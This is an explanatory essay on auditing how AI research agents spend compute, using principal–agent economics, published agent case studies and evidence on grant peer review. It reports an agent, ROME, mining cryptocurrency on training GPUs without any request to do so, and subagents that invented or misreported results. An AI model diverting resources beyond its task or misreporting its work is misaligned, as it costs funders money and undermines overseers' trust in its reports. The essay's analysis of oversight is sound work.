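# Auditing AI agents that spend computing power on research

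## Why research spending is hard to judge

An AI research agent plans experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and interprets the results, over many steps and with little human direction. It uses computing power, or compute, both for its own reasoning and for the experiments. Compute for experiments is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. The funder, which economists call the principal, pays for the compute and may be a laboratory, a company, a grant agency, or one person with a cloud account. An audit, done during or after the work, checks how the agent used the budget and whether its reported results hold.

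Research is harder to audit than bricklaying, where an auditor can check whether the wall was built. Most experiments fail, including most of the good ones, so a funder often gets nothing back and has to work out whether the experiment was still worth funding.

This difficulty arose between people long before it arose with machines. Economists study it as the principal–agent problem, in which an "agent" is anyone who acts for somebody else, usually with that person's money. Part of the trouble is hidden action, a choice by the agent that the funder cannot observe directly. A homeowner who pays a gardener by the hour and is away all day can see the lawn in the evening but not how hard the gardener worked, and a dry week can make even a hard worker's lawn look neglected. Another part is private information, which the agent has and the funder lacks. A mechanic who has inspected a car knows whether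 the brakes need replacing, but the driver has only the mechanic's word for it. Similarly, an AI agent that has run forty small pilot tests and hands over a one-paragraph summary has information about the tests that the funder does not.

Limited liability means that the funder can deny the agent a reward but cannot make it cover losses. Suppose a friend with no savings takes $100 of your money to a casino, and you agree to split any profit. He finds a bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying back $500. The bet loses $50 on average, so nobody should take it with their own money. But the friend's half of the $400 profit is worth $20 to him on average, and he owes nothing if he loses. You lose $70 on average. An AI agent is in much the same position. A funder can cut off its compute, retrain it or replace it, but the agent has nothing with which to compensate the funder for the GPU-hours.

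### How much money is involved

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published unusually detailed figures on its staff's use of AI agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the median person in the company's research organisation used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In July the median had been $162, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). Agents were also running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total runtime had been below the human total.

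OpenAI updated those numbers on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* report, with figures for October. Median use had reached $2,400 a day, 62% above September, and use at the 90th percentile had reached $23,000, up 105%, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Efosa Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…*, wrote of researchers burning "up to" $23,000 a day, but a tenth of them used at least that much. Runtime averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. Luke Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, had already estimated recent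 growth at that rate.

The dollar figures are based on list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same use of the models, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. The figures include running the agents but not the processors that run the agents' experiments, so the full compute bill is larger. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Part of the autumn rise may come from a switch to more expensive models.

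Research spending can be judged partly by how often agents complete their work. For delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents and better delegation could both have contributed to the rise, since researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

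These are real gains, but a funder also needs to know whether the experiments were worth running, since an agent can perfectly complete one that was not. OpenAI concedes that easily measured indicators, such as the amount of code its teams produce, have an uncertain relationship to research progress. In interviews, its researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", yet in a survey of 101 people the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. The survey measures how much the agents are valued by their users, who do not pay for them.

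A large bill doesn't show whether the spending was useful or wasteful. Fortune (2026) attributed the more than tenfold gap between the median and the heaviest users in August to comfort with the tools, since a few people had worked out how to run many agents and most were more hesitant. That may well be right, but the same gap would appear if the heavy users were simply less careful.

### Productive exploration, waste and self-serving spending

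A funder who judged each experiment by its result would punish good research that failed and reward luck. It is fairer to judge an experiment by what the agent and the funder could have known when it was funded.

Spending is productive exploration if what the funder could expect to learn was worth the computing power at the time, whatever the result. Suppose an idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would save the funder 10,000 GPU-hours on a later project if it did. A test that uses 500 GPU-hours has an expected saving of 1,000, so the funder should want it run, even though the idea will fail nine times out of ten. Spending is waste if what the funder could expect to learn was not worth the computing power and the agent gained nothing from it either. If earlier trials had cut the idea's chance to one in a hundred, the same test would still use 500 GPU-hours but have an expected saving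 of only 100.

A single failure is weak evidence that an agent is wasting compute. Suppose a funder thinks an agent is equally likely to pick experiments that succeed one time in ten or one time in a hundred. The first kind fails 90% of the time and the second 99%, so one failure raises the probability that the agent is wasting compute from 50% to about 52%. After ten failures in a row, which use 5,000 GPU-hours, the probability is only about 72%. A success on the first experiment would be far more informative, raising the probability that the agent chooses well from 50% to about 91%, but successes are rare and the calculation assumes that the success is real.

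That last assumption fails with self-serving spending, which raises the agent's score, prolongs its run or serves some other end instead of helping to answer the funder's question. The term describes behaviour, not motives. Earlier in 2026, for example, some companies ranked employees by how much AI they used. 凤凰网 described the resulting "tokenmaxxing", in which people used as much AI as they could without much regard for what it produced. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that customers pay for.) An employer can see that such spending served the ranking and not the work without knowing whether the employee was ambitious, worried about layoffs or just doing what the ranking seemed to reward. AI agents have also run up bills of this kind, and an auditor can classify their spending in the same way, by what it did to the score and what it did for the question.

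A pointless 500-hour run matters mostly because somebody else could have used the same machines for another experiment. An episode at OpenAI shows that researchers there had other uses waiting for processors that became free. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allotted to the training workloads it tracked for models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop.

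### Three agents with the same bill

For example, a funder might want to know whether a small language model gets better at arithmetic if it sees its training examples in order from easy to hard. Three AI agents study the question separately, each with 500 GPU-hours, enough to train ten models at 50 hours apiece. Each agent can check its models on a practice test, and an automatic scoring rule grades the agents on that same test. The funder reads only a final line from each agent about a separate, hidden test. All three lines are the same: no improvement found, 500 GPU-hours used.

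We can call the three agents the tester, the repeater and the tuner. The tester had a good idea and tested it properly. It trained five models with the new order and five with the old, and found no difference beyond the usual variation between runs. The repeater ran the same experiment, but three sound trials in the funder's own archive had already answered the question. The tuner trained all ten models with the new order and adjusted the settings after each look at the practice test. Its practice score and its grade both rose, but the gain vanished on the hidden test. Its runs could not have answered the funder's question whatever the scores had been, because it trained no models the old way under the same settings.

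The bill and the outcome are identical, so they cannot separate productive exploration from waste or from self-serving spending. Other records can:

| Record | Tester | Repeater | Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written before the first run | Five models each way | Five models each way | Five models each way |
| Earlier trials of the same question | None | Three, all negative | None |
| Full list of runs | Five new order, five old | Five new order, five old | Ten new order, settings changed each time |
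| Practice score over the ten runs | Flat | Flat | Rising |

An auditor can't tell the three agents apart from the plan alone, because they all filed the same one. The auditor can identify the agent that repeated earlier trials by checking the archive of those trials, since the agent's own log would look blameless. The list of runs shows which agent was tuning, provided it includes the runs that agent discarded, and the practice scores confirm it.

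Even with all four records, an auditor still has to use judgment. If the three earlier trials had contained a bug, the repeater's ten runs would have been a sensible replication. If the repeater had no access to the archive, the runs were still a waste for the funder, but the fault lies with whoever set up the project. The tuner's adjustments would have been proper if the funder had asked for the best settings rather than a comparison. An auditor therefore has to know what question the agent was given and what was known at the time, as well as which commands the agent ran.

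### Why a contract does not solve the problem

Paying for results and leaving the rest to the agent works badly for research, as the economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, a 1988 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 1989. He starts with an adviser who only recommends investments, for a flat fee, and so has no reason to lie. Problems arise when the work takes effort that the principal cannot see, when the agent knows the project's value better than the principal does, or when the agent has its own stake in the project, as a researcher does when their market value depends on it.

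Research has all of these problems, and Holmström lists five features that make it especially hard to contract for. It is risky, with a high chance of failure and a small chance of an extraordinary return. It is unpredictable, so nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every case. It is long-term and has several stages, and the funder might stop at any of them. It is labour-intensive, so there is a lot of effort to observe. It is also idiosyncratic, so there are few similar projects to compare a given project with.

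Most of the reasons research spending is hard to judge also apply to AI agents, with some changes. The labour is now largely machine runtime, and every step can be recorded, but at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, nobody can read all the records. The idiosyncrasy of research projects may be less of an obstacle than it was. Holmström noted that overlapping or competing projects can be worthwhile even when they duplicate work, because comparing them makes it easier to judge the people running them. He expected this to help little in innovation, where each project has its own risks. But a funder can give several copies of an AI agent the same question and see which ones spend oddly, although the extra copies also use compute.

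Holmström also puts the conflict between risk and reward into a small model. A project pays x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is luck, with variance σ². The principal sees x but cannot tell effort from luck. The agent receives a fixed salary plus a share α of x. A bigger share calls forth more effort, but it also exposes the agent to more luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. If effort costs the agent ke²/2, and r measures its dislike of risk, the best share is

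α = 1 / (1 + rkσ²).

A funder should rely less on results when the work is riskier. For example, when r and k both equal 1, a routine project with a variance of 0.25 calls for a share of 80%, while a research project with a variance of 4 calls for 20%. The agent's effort falls in the same proportion.

Holmström quotes an executive who tries to make people feel that "it's okay to fail", and agrees that innovation needs this tolerance. But he argues that when rewards depend less on results, closer monitoring of the agent's activities has to compensate. In his model, accurate monitoring is more valuable when the project is riskier.

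An AI agent draws no salary, and r may not mean anything for it, so nobody should use the formula to set a budget. But developers train and select agents by scores, which play some of the role that pay plays in the model. When luck dominates the results, a score based only on results mostly rewards luck, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Limited liability further reduces what the agent stands to lose on a long shot.

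Holmström also suggests removing the agent's alternatives. An employer who requires employees to come into the office doesn't need a bonus to stop them from watching television at home. In the arithmetic example, the funder could have hidden the practice score from the tuner. That would have ended the tuning, but it would also have taken away a number that the tester could have used to catch a broken run early.

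## How AI research agents have misspent compute

The tester, the repeater and the tuner are invented examples, but several teams have published records of how real agents spent their research budgets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could not answer their research question even though they had money left.

Most tests of AI agents on research have an automatic score, such as how fast a model trains. Much research has no such score, and somebody has to decide which ideas to try and when the evidence is good enough. To test agents on that kind of work, researchers took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's own authors then graded the agent's work as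 if they were reviewing it for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

### Six days, $3,000 and two rejections

One question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data, such as hospital records, becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

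Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, inside OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of credit for its own reasoning, separate GPU credit for experiments, a computer, access to the open web and six days, including a one-day extension. The papers' authors had helped set the budgets, which they thought were large enough. The agent could check both credit balances and the clock at any time.

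The persona paper got 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the alarm paper got 1, a "Strong Reject". The engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours and fixed almost every technical fault they met, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, which would have been an obvious waste of money, but this didn't happen.

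### Good ideas and small tests

The reviewers liked the agents' opening ideas, which resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, but problems began when the agents tested them. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some quick positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Its planned headline finding then failed an early test, and the agent used much of its GPU time to show that the negative result held on larger models.

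The alarm agent tried and abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Nearly all its tests used changes in the data that it had created artificially. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it had sought could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so the best ideas were the first to fail a weak test.

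Statisticians call a test underpowered if it is too small to detect a real effect reliably. In the earlier example, an idea had a one-in-ten chance of saving the funder 10,000 GPU-hours, and a full 500-hour test had an expected net gain of 500 GPU-hours. Suppose the agent instead runs a 50-hour test that would detect a working idea only three times in ten, and drops the idea if it sees nothing. This test uses 90% less compute but halves the expected net gain. The chance of finding a working idea is now only 3%, which is worth 300 GPU-hours, or 250 after subtracting the 50 used by the test.

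A negative result from the small test is also weak evidence against the idea. If the test never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea works from 10% to about 7%, and at 7% the full test is still worth running. An agent with other promising ideas might reasonably spend the remaining 450 hours on those. If it stops instead, it has used 50 hours without giving the funder a good reason to drop the idea. Spending too little on a good idea therefore also wastes compute, and a spending cap cannot catch this because the agent never gets near the cap.

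### The money left over

The persona agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the alarm agent about 40%, so each left roughly $1,800 to $2,000 unspent. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

An agent that has answered its question should stop, even with money left. These agents stopped before answering theirs, although their own reviews showed the question was still open and the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest of the money. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work far more slowly. Other researchers saw the same problem on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, where someone had to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue each time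 it stopped early.

Spending the rest of the budget might not have improved the papers. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. They also repeated the alarm question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent program, Codex, this time with a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left.

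GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different ideas before it began to scale up a candidate, which partly explains why its experiments, too, were underpowered. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, which covered a couple of drafts. The cap limited the agent's total spending but did not make it save money for the experiments that mattered most.

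Spending limits can also cause waste. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note that an agent that hits its limit halfway through a task has used up tokens on an unfinished answer. They describe early experiments in which agents could predict what a task would need but were not necessarily good at dividing up a budget. In one proposed remedy, the AI estimates how much each extra dollar would improve quality on each task, and a standard optimisation algorithm splits the money. This preserved more quality than having an AI split the budget directly, and the advantage grew as budgets got tighter.

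### The 48-hour gate and the AI reviewers

In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents settle on an approach too early, so they added a gate. An agent could not start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent can call on) rated its exploration as sufficient. This was a weak check because the subagent was subordinate to the agent it was checking. The persona agent still stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent explored into the second day, but it committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own plan. Even a gate without this exception would only have delayed the writing, because it could not make the agent use the time to test its ideas properly.

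The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with. One subagent reviewed the finished paper, seeing only the paper and a conference review form, and the agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in at least fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but it buried the serious ones among minor complaints and usually gave a "Weak Reject" to work that the human reviewers rejected outright.

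The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, although both had the time and money to do so. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

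The two papers cannot show whether a funder could use such reviews to stop a failing project before it spends more, because both papers were bad. AI reviewers that gave every paper a bad review would have given these two bad reviews as well. Somebody would have to run the same reviewers on good papers to see whether they can recognise one.

### No cheating found

The researchers read the raw logs of the model's calls and all the code that the agents saved. They spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They found no significant reward hacking, meaning no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion look better. If anything, the agents erred in the opposite direction, dropping attractive initial claims in favor of negative results. Subagents invented or misreported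 results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the problem each time.

Settling so early on a negative result is better described as waste than as reward hacking, though some members of the group thought it was close to reward hacking. It saved the agents a lot of work, but it did not earn them good scores, since reviewers kept rejecting the papers, and the logs contained no evidence that it served another purpose. The set-up may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they could not answer the question.

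The study's findings may not generalise far. It covers two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to compare it with. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Some outside experts thought a more tightly controlled agent program would have fixed part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. The run in Codex is some evidence against that, since a different model in a different program made most of the same mistakes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), an earlier case study, also provides some evidence against it. Three of its four attempts to produce a research paper with a chain of six AI agents failed during implementation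 or evaluation.

Stronger models have also appeared since. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* scores Claude Opus 5 at 61 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 on a broad index of useful tasks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, rated Fable 5.1 the best model for most demanding work when it came out. GPT-6 Astra has been released since then. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well agents choose experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 has since used compute more efficiently than human experts.

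Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 may be a poor test because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research, though the group was trying to get fuller access. No results from these runs seem to have come out yet, so it is unclear how many of the failures remain.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

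*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the clearest case of an agent diverting research compute. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score, to train a model called ROME to carry out software tasks. ROME was the subject of the research and was not doing research itself, but the GPUs it diverted belonged to a research project.

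During training, ROME used some of those GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, this took compute away from training, raised costs and created legal risks. The report does not give the number of GPU-hours lost.

The team discovered the mining through firewall alerts, not its training curves. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic.

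Nobody had asked for mining, and the tasks did not require it. The logs are good evidence that the agent started it, but much weaker evidence of why. The team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of giving an agent tools and training it by reinforcement learning. An instrumental behaviour helps with some further goal, as earning money helps with most goals. That could be the explanation, but the team identifies no goal that the coins would have served and gives no evidence that mining raised ROME's training score.

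Whatever the answer, the spending was self-serving, because the agent used the GPUs for something other than their intended work. A limit on the number of GPUs would probably not have prevented this, since the agent used machines that the team had already set aside for training.

The team built test tasks to elicit unsafe behaviour from an agent, and prepared examples of safe behaviour for further training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

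### Ten weeks of recorded failures

An agent can misspend compute by continuing too long as well as by giving up early. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks trying to improve the design of an image-recognition model, submitting about 150 jobs and using roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. After each job, a script handed control back to the agent, so it went on to the next idea until the researchers stopped it.

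The agent changed one thing at a time. Before each job it wrote down the idea, the reason for trying it, any earlier work behind it, the exact change and the compute it expected to use. Afterwards it added the result and marked the idea as accepted or discarded. If accuracy had improved, the agent kept the change in the design. Otherwise it undid the change but left the entry in the log. The repeater should have checked an archive like this. When the researchers briefly dropped the fixed format to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse.

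Anyone can use the log to work out how many of the agent's ideas led to improvements. The agent accepted 36% of its ideas in the first phase, 38% in the second, 32% in the third and only 2 out of 18 in the last, or roughly three in ten overall. These rates may overstate its success, because the researchers did not budget for repeating every accepted change and some of the smaller gains may be luck. For example, the last change accepted in the first phase raised accuracy from 95.09% to 95.10%, which is one more picture classified correctly on a standard test set of 10,000.

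On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points over the first two phases, and the first change the agent tried accounted for about 80% of that gain. Most of the GPU-hours went to large final runs on ImageNet, a much bigger collection, where the agent's accepted changes raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The researchers decided not to use another week of GPU time to confirm this improvement.

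Some of the 70% of ideas that the agent discarded were worth testing. Many needed little compute, the median run took about two and a half hours, and a clear negative result helped the agent rule out a direction. Compute was more likely to have been wasted during the long plateaus. Late in the first phase, the agent tried 29 ideas, mostly changes to settings, and accepted six, with an average gain of 0.17 points. In the last phase, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same design. By then, its records gave it good reason to expect little from another small change.

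The researchers accept much of the blame, since they had told the agent to build on the current best design and undo anything that did not improve it. That rule rewards small, safe changes and makes it hard to return to an earlier design or combine two ideas that fail separately. When the researchers gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change the code more freely, the share of its ideas that altered code rose from 5% to 76%. The agent also showed some caution of its own. After a bold idea failed, it kept to safe ones for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Because the study had only one run and no comparison, it cannot show how much the instructions and the agent's own caution each contributed.

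Nobody picked these cases at random, so they cannot show how common each fault is. They do show which records exposed it:

| Observed failure | Case | Type | Evidence that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping good ideas after small tests | Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Waste | Planned and actual hours of exploration in the logs; expert criticism of the data |
| Stopping with most of the credit unspent and the question unanswered | Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Waste | Spending records read alongside the agent's own rejections |
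| Adding caveats to a failing paper instead of starting again | Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Waste | Successive drafts and their AI reviews |
| Spending most of the money before scaling up a candidate | Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Waste | Timing of the spending |
| Trying more variations on an exhausted design | Safdar and Saadeldin | Waste, partly due to the researchers' rules | Log of accepted and discarded ideas |
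| Mining cryptocurrency on training GPUs | *Let It Flow*, ROME | Self-serving spending | Firewall alerts matched with training logs |

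## Reviewing proposals before the money is spent

ROME's mining, the underpowered tests and the weeks of small variations were all discovered after the agents had used the compute. Funders would rather catch a bad experiment beforehand, and they usually try to do this by having experts review a written proposal. Funders of research done by people have used this method for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how well it works.

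### From proposals to a funding line

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, gives out more than $30 billion a year. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes how the agency chooses which projects to fund. At the time, its standard grant, the R01, averaged $1.7 million over three to five years, and about one application in five succeeded.

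At NIH, three members of an expert panel read each application and give it a first score. The panel then meets to discuss roughly the better half, and every member submits a final score anonymously. NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same panel has reviewed. An application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of the others. Each branch of NIH funds its applications in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out. The worst percentile it can afford to fund is called the payline. NIH makes some exceptions, but the score usually determines whether an application is funded.

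NIH tells reviewers to ignore the budget and judge only the science, which is tolerable when most grants are about the same size. A funder of compute can't do that, because one experiment may need 50 GPU-hours and another 5,000. If both have the same expected benefit, the first offers a hundred times as much per GPU-hour, but a panel that judged only the science would give them the same score.

### What the scores predict

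Grants with better review scores have better results on average. An analysis of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 examined how each grant's percentile score related to the papers, citations and patents that followed. It compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and university. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

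In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analyzed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with percentiles of 20 or better. Among these, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the score identifies the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. Only grants with percentiles of 2 or better clearly stood out. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

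The two analyses disagree partly because they cover different ranges of scores. The larger one includes grants with percentiles worse than 40, which would have no chance of funding today, since paylines seldom go beyond 20. A score can separate strong applications from weak ones and still be nearly useless for telling the strong ones apart. Similarly, height helps a great deal in getting onto a professional basketball team but is much less useful for predicting which players will score the most points.

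The analyses also measure different things. Among the better-scored grants, each extra percentile point was associated with about 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a ten-point gap corresponded to a difference of about 96. Citation totals in the full data had an average of 291 and a standard deviation of 574, so luck and other factors could easily outweigh that difference. Following the scores would give some benefit to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but very little to somebody choosing between two good proposals.

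Citations are also a rough measure of good research. Fang and colleagues point out that papers received about twice as many citations in 2004 as in 1980, while paylines became stricter, so the two trends could produce a correlation even if reviewers had no foresight. This objection is weaker against the larger analysis, which compared grants from the same year. A more serious problem is that both analyses include only grants that NIH funded, so neither can show what the rejected applications would have achieved.

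### Reviewers of the same proposal disagree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated NIH's review procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They measured agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability is 1 when reviewers always give the same application the same score, and 0 when one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

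The estimated agreement between reviewers was zero, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

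This result, which some people have cited as proof that peer review is arbitrary, has the same problem of range as the citation studies. NIH had funded all 25 applications, so all were probably good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked at a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, including ones that NIH had rejected. The reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they removed roughly the worst third of the applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero.

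A formula shows why this happens. If τ² is the variance in quality between proposals, σ² is the variance between reviewers of the same proposal, and n is the number of reviewers, then

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose a funder screens out the weak proposals, and those left are so alike that τ² is a tenth of what it was, while the reviewers disagree as much as before. The reliability of three reviewers falls from 0.61 to about 0.13 because the proposals are harder to tell apart, not because the reviewers have become worse at judging them. The funder would need thirty reviewers per proposal to get back to 0.61.

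The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found similar average reliabilities, from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers, so replacing reviewers who often disagree with others would not help much. The researchers expect clearer criteria to help more, though still only a little.

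A meeting can make reviewers appear to agree more than they do. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on the NIH experiment, reports agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within each panel, but between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels had reached different opinions.

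### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers of a proposal have to predict how the work will turn out, so some disagreement is natural, but reviewers also disagree about finished work. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 and on 203 of 882 in 2021. The 2021 rate was 23%, compared with the 35% that random decisions would have produced.

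About half of the papers that one committee accepted were ones that the other turned down. Some of these were close calls, and counting near misses as agreement cuts the overall disagreement in 2021 from 23% to 16%. The organisers also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee turned down | Share expected from random decisions |
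|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special attention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual acceptances, without the borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual acceptances plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

A funder who can pay for three of a hundred proposals is in much the same position as the committees choosing papers for special attention. They picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on only three. The committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than quality is. Even so, a funder with a small budget shouldn't rely much on the exact ranking of its proposals.

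### Novel ideas and split votes

Besides disagreeing at random, which affects all ideas equally, reviewers may be biased against unusual ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals among 142 researchers, producing 2,130 scores.

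Researchers scored proposals lower when the topic was close to their own work. Reviewers closest to the topic gave scores about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those furthest from it. Because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness to the topic must have caused the difference. One explanation is that specialists notice more faults.

The team measured novelty by looking for pairs of medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored worse. This evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate uses only 689 of the scores. The team could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

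*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a similar pattern at other funders. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same score and budget. The average funding rate was 21.4%, so this was a relative drop of 7–9%. Researchers who had taken more risks with their NIH grants were also less likely to have them renewed.

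A single score for "impact" may be part of the problem, because it mixes the value of a success with its likelihood. If one idea has a one-in-ten chance of saving a funder 10,000 GPU-hours and another is certain to save 1,000, their expected savings are equal, but a cautious reviewer may well score the first lower. If the funder asks separately for the chance of success and the size of the gain, it can multiply them itself.

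Azoulay and colleagues retell the best-known case of a review panel misjudging a proposal. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects, including one to change chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers unanimously thought that project would fail and advised him to drop it. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the project they had advised against. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. The case cannot show how often panels are wrong, because we seldom hear from people who ignored similar advice and failed.

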